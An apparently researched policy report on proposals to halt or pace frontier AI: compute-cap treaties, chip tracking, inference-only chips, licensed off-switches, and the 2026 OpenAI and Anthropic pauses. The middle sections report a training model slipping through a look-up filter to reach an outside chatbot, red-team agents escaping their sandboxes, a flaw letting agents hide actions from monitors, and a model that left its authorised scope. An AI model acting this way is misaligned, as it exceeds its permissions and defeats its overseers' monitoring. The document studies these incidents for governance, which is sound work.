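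Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They think racing is worse, since they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. In the earlier illustration, each year of delay led to as many deaths as 0.38 percentage points of extinction risk. A 20-year halt would then have to lower the risk by about 7.6 points, or three-quarters of that 10%, to prevent as many deaths as it caused. People who don't count future generations would therefore need to believe that the halt would remove most of the risk, while those who do would accept a much smaller reduction.

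### Finding the chips and watching them

Under the treaty, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity-use data, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This limit fits the thresholds well, because an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

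Governments have so far tracked chips poorly. American export controls have covered advanced AI chips since October 2022, but according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that need authorisation to run, the controls govern sales without checking where the chips end up. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of routing more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Chips worth an estimated $1 billion reached forbidden destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips, a quarter of the number that trained Astra. Investigators pieced such cases together months or years later from shipping and payment records.

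If China joined a treaty, Beijing could count the chips smuggled into the country. They are hidden from American officials but not necessarily from Chinese ones, and most of them presumably sit in ordinary data centres. But Beijing would have to admit to owning them, and they would be the easiest chips to leave off a declaration.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing a halt. In their summary of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they call detecting hidden capacity the determining problem. Checks inside a registered data centre do not help find an unregistered one.

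Even when chips are registered, inspectors have to work out what they are doing. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that during training, every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin, so heavy traffic flows through the whole cluster. When a model answers users' questions, small groups of chips can work separately. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would use this difference by letting inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would hamper training far more than ordinary use. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

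That rule protects the treaty, but if the checks were not ready when the treaty took effect, operators would have to shut down data centres full of harmless chips, which would hurt everyone who relies on existing AI. The checks are not ready now. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless activity from dangerous activity. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that no technology yet exists to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools would probably take some time to become solid, though he thinks this matters less because a cheat would need an enormous number of chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the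 United States to speed up work on these tools now, whether or not a halt follows.

Human inspectors might be ready sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, so inspections could support pacing as well as a halt. But they would also expose each company's trade secrets to a rival country, and they would not cover undeclared laboratories.

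### Limits on research

Because methods keep improving, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The ban would have to cover publication too, since a paper describing a better training method helps everyone who reads it.

Many scientists would object to this more strongly than to a limit on chips, and in the United States a ban on publication would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions would be narrow, though they expect the list of restricted research might grow. Someone would also have to decide what belongs on that list. Belrose's point about overlap also applies here. If alignment and capabilities work are almost inseparable, the treaty could ban some of the research it is meant to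 make time for.

Checking would be intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using automatic classifiers to scan everything users and AI models write to each other for signs that a model is helping with forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so governments could have high confidence only if nearly every relevant cluster in the world had a classifier. The classifiers would also scan people's medical questions and private letters, and a government could just as easily use them to look for dissidents.

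The restrictions on research are the weakest part of the treaty. If researchers keep publishing better methods, the cap becomes ineffective within years, but a free society would find it hard to accept the measures needed to stop them. A milder version might restrict only the large companies, where most expensive experiments take place. That would only slow improvement, so the halt would last years instead of decades.

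### Responding to a violation

The coalition would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, it would disrupt the forbidden project. Scher's talk mentions destroying infrastructure as one possible way to do this. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in TIME, though a treaty would at least settle beforehand who could authorise an attack and on what evidence.

Such measures might work against a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. If one cheated, the other's realistic response would be to resume its own development, so detecting cheating early matters more between them than punishing it.

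### Chips that cannot train

The hardwired pause would avoid some of this checking by making the chips unsuitable for training. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), a computer scientist and co-author of the proposal, says 26 researchers are behind it. He argues that inference-only chips could not advance the frontier even if someone stole them or smuggled them abroad.

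A chip could be built to run AI models well but train them poorly, because the two tasks place different demands on hardware. To produce one token, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations, which a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second can finish in 0.2 milliseconds. But the chip also has to fetch every parameter from memory. If each parameter takes up one byte and the memory delivers 3 trillion bytes a second, this takes about 33 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units sit idle for more than 99% of that time. Serving several users at once lets the chip use each fetched parameter for more than one token, but Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, still put the units' utilisation below 10%. So a chip with much less arithmetic power and more memory could produce answers just as well.

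Unlike running a model, training one requires chips to update its parameters and store the new values. According to Holliday, an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for these updates, and manufacturers could also make it run only approved models.

The most extreme version builds one model's parameters permanently into a chip's circuits. Such a chip can't be used to train a model, because training requires changing the parameters. In early 2026, Turing Post reported that the company Taalas was demonstrating a product of this kind. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon described a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025). Until now these chips have made little commercial sense, because better models soon make them obsolete. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the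 race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the economist Barry Eichengreen, writing with Fithian and Holliday, pointed out that a pause would remove that problem. But if someone found a dangerous flaw in a hardwired model, its developer couldn't fix it with more training, and operators would have to filter the model's answers or replace the chips.

The pause would also leave some routes to progress open. Better software around an existing model can make it more useful, and AI agents running on inference-only chips could continue doing research. But those agents could not train their own successors, at least while the supply of training-capable chips was under control.

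#### Why the supply chain might allow it

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and just three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. A few governments could therefore stop production or require factories to make only approved designs. *AI breakout time* adds that sales of $400 million machines are much easier to trace than sales of $40,000 chips.

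China has come closest to building its own complete supply chain, but Fithian says it can make only the second-best type of lithography machine and still imports other components. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex. That judgement may not hold for ten years, especially since a pause would give a determined state another reason to try. Fithian says imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one with it, and the full ten-year plan assumes that both the United States and China want it.

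#### What would happen to existing chips?

New designs would not affect the chips already in data centres, so governments would register those chips, check that nobody was using them for training, and phase them out as inference-only chips arrived. Fithian expects registration to go well in the United States because companies report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to deduct its cost. Some training-capable chips could go to internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use them openly for declared work.

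Krueger says more than 99.9% of existing chips could be located and governed. At today's efficiency, a hidden 0.1% would not be an emergency. If the world has 20 million chips, 0.1% is 20,000, which could repeat a training run of Astra's size in about two years if gathered in one place. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday estimate that a cheat who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world throughout that they were doing something else.

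But efficiency will improve. The table shows how many chips someone would need to repeat Astra's training run within a year, assuming the original run took 100,000 chips five months.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42,000 | 5,500 | 720 |
| 2-fold | 42,000 | 1,300 | 41 |
| 3-fold | 42,000 | 170 | 1 |

The one-chip figure is not a serious forecast, since a pause would prevent the large experiments that lead to many improvements. But even if training efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, inspectors would eventually be looking for hundreds of chips instead of tens of thousands. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that hiding would become easier as training grows more efficient, and they make the length of the pause depend on how fast that happens. Ten years therefore seems optimistic unless progress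 in training methods slows greatly. The research preserves could make this worse, since everyone could read their results, including anyone with hidden chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about this than the table suggests. They grant that a cheat who needs fewer chips can more easily acquire them outside an agreement, but they don't think chip tracking fails at any particular cluster size. As the number of chips needed falls, governments could tighten control over the factories by also tracking the machines that make chips. That would limit new supplies but would not find chips hidden before the pause began.

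A pause can also become harder to sustain over time if ordinary chip production continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and to restart in 2040. Each country stays in the agreement only while it would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Even if both comply, their stocks of chips keep growing, so a country that started cheating in 2039 could pass the frozen frontier in less time than one that started in 2035. The hardwired pause has an advantage here because most of the new chips would be useless for training.

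It would probably also cost less than the compute treaty. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and chipmakers could keep making chips to run them. Owners of existing chips would lose money if they had to retire them early, though companies usually write off such equipment within about six years. Investors who had funded the development of better models would lose more. Eichengreen and his co-authors answer the objection that their plan would slow AI by saying that this is its purpose. By the earlier break-even figure, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 3.8 percentage points, or by 1.9 if existing models could deliver half of the medical gains.

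### How should a halt end?

The hardwired pause has a planned length of about ten years, but Krueger wants an indefinite moratorium, so even its co-authors may not agree about when to stop. Finke looked for guidance in the main arms-control and environmental treaties. None sets conditions for ending the treaty because it has succeeded. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement to cap training compute, and that nobody can remotely switch off another country's chips. States would therefore keep their word mainly to protect their reputations. He expects governments to raise the cap in steps, each tied to a condition. Most importantly, a condition should track whether the danger has fallen, even though companies with money at stake will try to satisfy it only on paper. It should also leave governments enough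 freedom that they aren't tempted to cheat, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met. These aims conflict. For example, everyone can tell when a date has passed, but that doesn't show that the danger has fallen.

The simplest end condition for a halt is a fixed period followed by a vote on renewal. Developers who expected the vote to fail would spend the last years getting ready to race, and companies would lobby governments as the date approached. An agreement with no end condition would avoid this, and the parties could still end it by mutual consent under the general law of treaties. But it might continue long after the danger had passed, because any one party could refuse to end it.

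The governments could instead ask a council of experts to compare the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. A government that feared mass unemployment more than extinction, or that was more willing to take risks than the experts, could reject the answer. The governments could give the council a narrower task whose result would be easier to check, such as judging whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems. One of these might be finding a way to prove mathematically that an AI system meets certain safety requirements. But nobody knows whether such proofs are achievable for large models, and they would not settle what to do about unemployment or misuse.

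Finke recommends a combination in which the agreement runs for a fixed period and sets up a new organisation at the start. When the period ended, that organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely resume. This gives researchers time to learn what the conditions should be, and governments don't have to agree on them in advance. However, governments would have to sign without knowing what would end the restrictions, and many would refuse.

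So he would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the signatories would need to be free of the treaty before it finished building. But four months seems short when the state leaving is a leading power, because it could build legally during that time and begin training the day the notice ran out. A longer notice period would protect the others from this but leave all the signatories more exposed to an outsider. Under the hardwired pause, the departing state would first have to obtain training-capable chips that nobody was making, so leaving would take longer whatever notice the treaty required.

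### Who would hold the power to enforce it?

Belrose warned in 2023 that the power needed to enforce a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else. That comparison is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks progress will stall would be accepting the inspectors, the research bans and a council of two governments to avoid a danger they don't expect.

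The enforcers' power depends on the technology. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip whose parts each work only while they have a valid licence. The chip generates a random number, the holder of a secret key signs it, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key built into its circuits. Because each number is new, the chance that an old licence will match is about one in 10²⁵. In the worked example, every part of the chip needs two new licences a day. By withholding licences, whoever holds the secret key could stop a country's AI within about a day, including the systems that its hospitals and banks depend on.

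If one government held the key, others would have good reason to refuse the chips. Some proposals therefore have the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Finke notes that each signatory could then halt development by withholding its key. That prevents any single country from racing, but it also lets each one threaten the others over trade or territory. The danger would be smaller if the licence covered only training, not existing services.

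Inference-only chips have an advantage because nobody needs to hold a key once a factory has built the restriction into the hardware. But if the chips run only approved models, whoever approves the models has the power to decide what AI may tell people. A government could reject a model for its politics while calling it unsafe.

The companies whose models received approval would also benefit, because no newcomer could train a better one for ten years. Eichengreen and his co-authors admit that these developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Fist and colleagues test any policy by whether it avoids this kind of outcome, and they reject new regulatory bodies that are likely to concentrate power in a few companies. A pause could meet that test more easily if governments controlled prices, or required developers to license their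 approved models to any chipmaker that wanted to build them into its chips.

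## What have AI companies paused or promised to slow?

The only pauses so far have been voluntary ones by OpenAI and Anthropic, and each covered only part of one company's work. No government has yet ordered a frontier developer to stop training.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei has since written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead of a few months isn't significant, Anthropic will hardly ever meet its condition for pausing, and Anthropic decides what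 counts as significant.

In June Anthropic offered to slow down if all its rivals did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promises that Anthropic will stop, regardless of what its rivals do, if it no longer believes it possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz replied that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover that safe AI was impossible, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did.

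### The stops of 2026

| Step | What stopped | What continued | How long | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Sales of existing models | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Nobody has published a check |
| OpenAI, September | In-house training and use of its most capable models | Services for customers | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Two outside groups reviewed some systems, but not the dates |
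| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Work on later models | No end date announced | Anyone can see whether a model goes on sale |
| Anthropic, pretraining | The start of pretraining for its next model | Small-scale research and some new releases | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | Embedded evaluators, if Anthropic shows them enough |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Safety and security work, and all work with older models | 14 days for each model | As above |

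OpenAI's August pause, which Axios reported on 18 August, followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the largest run began. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* noted that the September pause was the company's second in three months. That pause followed a smaller incident, which OpenAI described in much more detail.

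Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a gap in the filter on internet address look-ups and used it to query an outside chatbot, which its task did not allow. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown that staff expected never happened.

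OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The phrase "with tool-use" may apply to the whole list or only to inference, which means running a finished model. Pretraining uses no tools, so if the phrase applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued throughout the pause.

That pause has ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October but did not tell the public until 23 October.

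During the 11-day pause, OpenAI gave teams of AI agents some of its code and a few hints, and had them try to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some got out, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and tightened its network. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that a great deal of web software relies on, so the work benefited people outside the company too. These containment improvements make it harder for a model to reach the internet without permission, but they don't train models not to try, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps.

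Outside checks were limited. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

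OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November OpenAI was publishing measurements for GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, so shelving Astra had not delayed its model development.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is longer than either of OpenAI's pauses but harder to see. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and he will extend the delay if that work is unfinished in January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that he said no incident had prompted the delay.

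Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, into safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has also begun to require restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

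Customers noticed little change. Anthropic is holding back general release of some newer models until it can better detect misuse, but it released two others, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Tech Trenches asked how outsiders could know that the delay had happened, since they never saw Anthropic's original date and won't see when pretraining begins. The best evidence is the company's stock-market filing of 26 October, in which it told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

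Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Six weeks is half the lead over a rival that is three months behind, but between 6% and 12% of the extra year or two he hoped pacing would gain. The gain is smaller still if rivals continue at full speed.

#### What a waiting period does

The 14-day wait instead slows the loop in which AI helps build better AI. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff must wait two weeks before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

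At present a wait costs little, because researchers go on using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make them k times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days sets them back by

W × (1 − 1/k)

days of work. With k at 1.5, a 14-day wait costs less than five days, and a 90-day wait costs 30.

A required wait after each model would matter far more under full recursive self-improvement. If each model could build a better one in a week, there could be 52 generations in a year without a rule. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about 17, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four, however clever the models became. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The comparison is fair for the 90-day wait, but the 14-day wait would still leave people very little time to study each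 generation.

The rule also leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. If safety and capabilities research overlap as much as Belrose thought, much useful capabilities work could qualify for the exemption even if Anthropic applied the rule in good faith.

### From the employees' statement to a bill

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond what anyone can understand or control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated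 AI development.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, but none of them promised to do so, and the statement contains no date or threshold. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car unless the driver can turn it off.

The personal comments below the statement differ considerably. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only internationally and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

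In his September essay, Amodei turned the request into three steps. In the first, every frontier company would give outside specialists, from METR for example, ongoing employee-like access. These embedded evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and OpenAI followed within days. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent it can be verified.

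The later steps depend heavily on the first, because evaluators who work inside a company could see whether a promised delay was real, which outsiders can't do now.

In November Amodei described the legislation he wants, which would cover only frontier companies. Diario TI gives the fullest account of its five parts.

1. *Risk assessments.* Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one in-house, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
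2. *Testing and audits.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. A regulator could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* This is the wait of 60 to 90 days, with safety work exempt. A qualified agency could extend it.
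5. *Pacing.* A regulator could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless its safeguards had improved to match.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute, but he proposes no figures. Capability thresholds avoid a weakness of compute caps, which allow more capable models every year as methods improve. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a regulator who wanted to stop a run beforehand would have to rely on forecasts.

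Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although the second and fifth parts of his proposed law would let a regulator halt a particular company's training. He objects to a general halt for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get ahead in AI, AI has great benefits, and he thinks careful developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would address only the first reason.

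### Limiting how clever a model may be

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as developers grew more confident in their safety methods and as human abilities increased. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards.

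This differs from Amodei's plan in what it treats as the danger. Under his plan, a company that waited each time and kept its safeguards up to date could build a system of any intelligence. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On that view, a system could be too intelligent to build even if it passed every safety test.

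A limit of this kind needs a measure of intelligence. Pachocki had suggested one a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he published scores that AI companies usually keep secret. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it assigns to the token that comes next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the test text.

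Suppose the text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The score is

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0, so lower is better. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between roughly two equally likely tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with that level |
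|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An OpenAI model used on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", of a kind he can't predict |

The differences look small but matter because new abilities have appeared along the way, though nobody foresaw which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki fears that AI could produce a rush of new pretraining methods as early as 2027, as it has just done in mathematics, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

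He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going past it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Developers can watch perplexity fall during a training run, so they could stop when it reached the limit. A limit on perplexity also stays useful for longer than one on compute, because better training methods lower perplexity just as extra chips do.

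#### Why the scores are hard to compare

The most awkward problem is that companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same line of code equally well, so that the values of −ln p add up to 8 for each. If one model's software cuts the line into ten tokens and the other's into eight, the first scores 0.8 and the second 1.0. On OpenAI's scale, that is about the distance between a 2026 model and GPT-3.5. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead, which would remove this distortion.

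The scores also depend on the choice of text. OpenAI's come from a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Rivals don't normally have that code, and a model trained on more software of a similar kind would score better without being more intelligent in general. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because OpenAI let it use the test and both companies split text into tokens the same way.

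Most importantly, perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. As Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those models came from later stages of training and from longer reasoning. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's score, the agreement would have slowed very little of that progress. Pachocki admits this weakness and wants to use perplexity together with other measurements, but he did not say which ones or where the first limit should be.

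Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own scores. He concedes that Anthropic may have to wait until at least 14 December, because US securities law restricts what a newly listed company can say.

### Law, industry agreement and the White House Accord

The two companies differ most over who would enforce a limit. Amodei says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves alone. He wants compulsory rules like those for aviation and medicines, with a regulator that can stop training. Under his proposal, American states could pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for harm it carelessly caused.

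Altman and Brockman write about shared standards that developers commit themselves to. They complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies work to comparable standards, and say that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen if a company broke the standards. Altman also told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Still, his November proposal wouldn't protect a cautious company from a rival that signs and then cheats.

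An agreement among companies could also violate antitrust law, which in the United States generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A good motive is a weak defence against such a charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that bidding would lead to unsafe work. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised one another not to train any model scoring below 0.7, a court might treat the promise similarly. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A statute would avoid the problem, because companies may lobby for a law together and then each obey it. A company that delays its own model without consulting anyone, as Anthropic did, may also avoid it.

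The closest AI companies have come to a joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

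The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

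The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

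The Accord's four layers don't limit how fast a signatory may develop its models. Amodei presents the Accord as a step towards embedded evaluators, but that description is generous because an auditor who visits to assess a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. In September, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) had already accused him of putting commerce first in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but "is not worried enough to delay going public", and argues that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead at the time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its filing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development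 or release timelines", which gives the critics some support.

An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), lists ways a slowdown could benefit AI companies. It might head off harsher laws, such as the ban on superintelligence that Senator Sanders has proposed. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. Companies that had spent enormous sums on their models could focus on earning the money back, and could cite safety as the reason if progress stalled anyway. METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has accelerated makes that last motive unlikely, at least for that company, but the others remain plausible.

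Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether investors saw the delay as a sacrifice. The shares rose by about 7% to 9% on the day of the essay, but a large index was adding the company that day, which obliged some funds to buy. Amodei had also written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell on the news.

A better test is whether the proposals would hurt Anthropic, and at least one, the longer wait, could hurt it badly. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress wrote the longer wait the same way, it would hold back the leading company while letting those behind use their newest models at once. The wait would also do the most harm to companies that had automated the most research, and Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's. Export controls and costly audits, on the other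 hand, would favour the companies already at the top, including Anthropic.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes political commentary, he complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" would help incumbents keep out new competitors. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, but this answers the second complaint only until one of them grows large enough to compete. Amodei offers less in reply to the first complaint, asking only for clear procedures before an authority can block a model.

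Karpf worries instead that there would be too little government. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Without such a law, he expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. They would work beside people paid several times as much and would eventually apply for the same jobs. Amodei's November proposal would address the lack of legal force by making access compulsory, but nobody has yet said who would pay the evaluators.

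Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but thinks it is too weak. He believes the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies can easily write risk assessments that satisfy the law but reveal little. He says Anthropic itself has produced one safety framework for a California law and keeps another for its real decisions. He thinks tests and audits need consequences that Amodei has yet to spell out.

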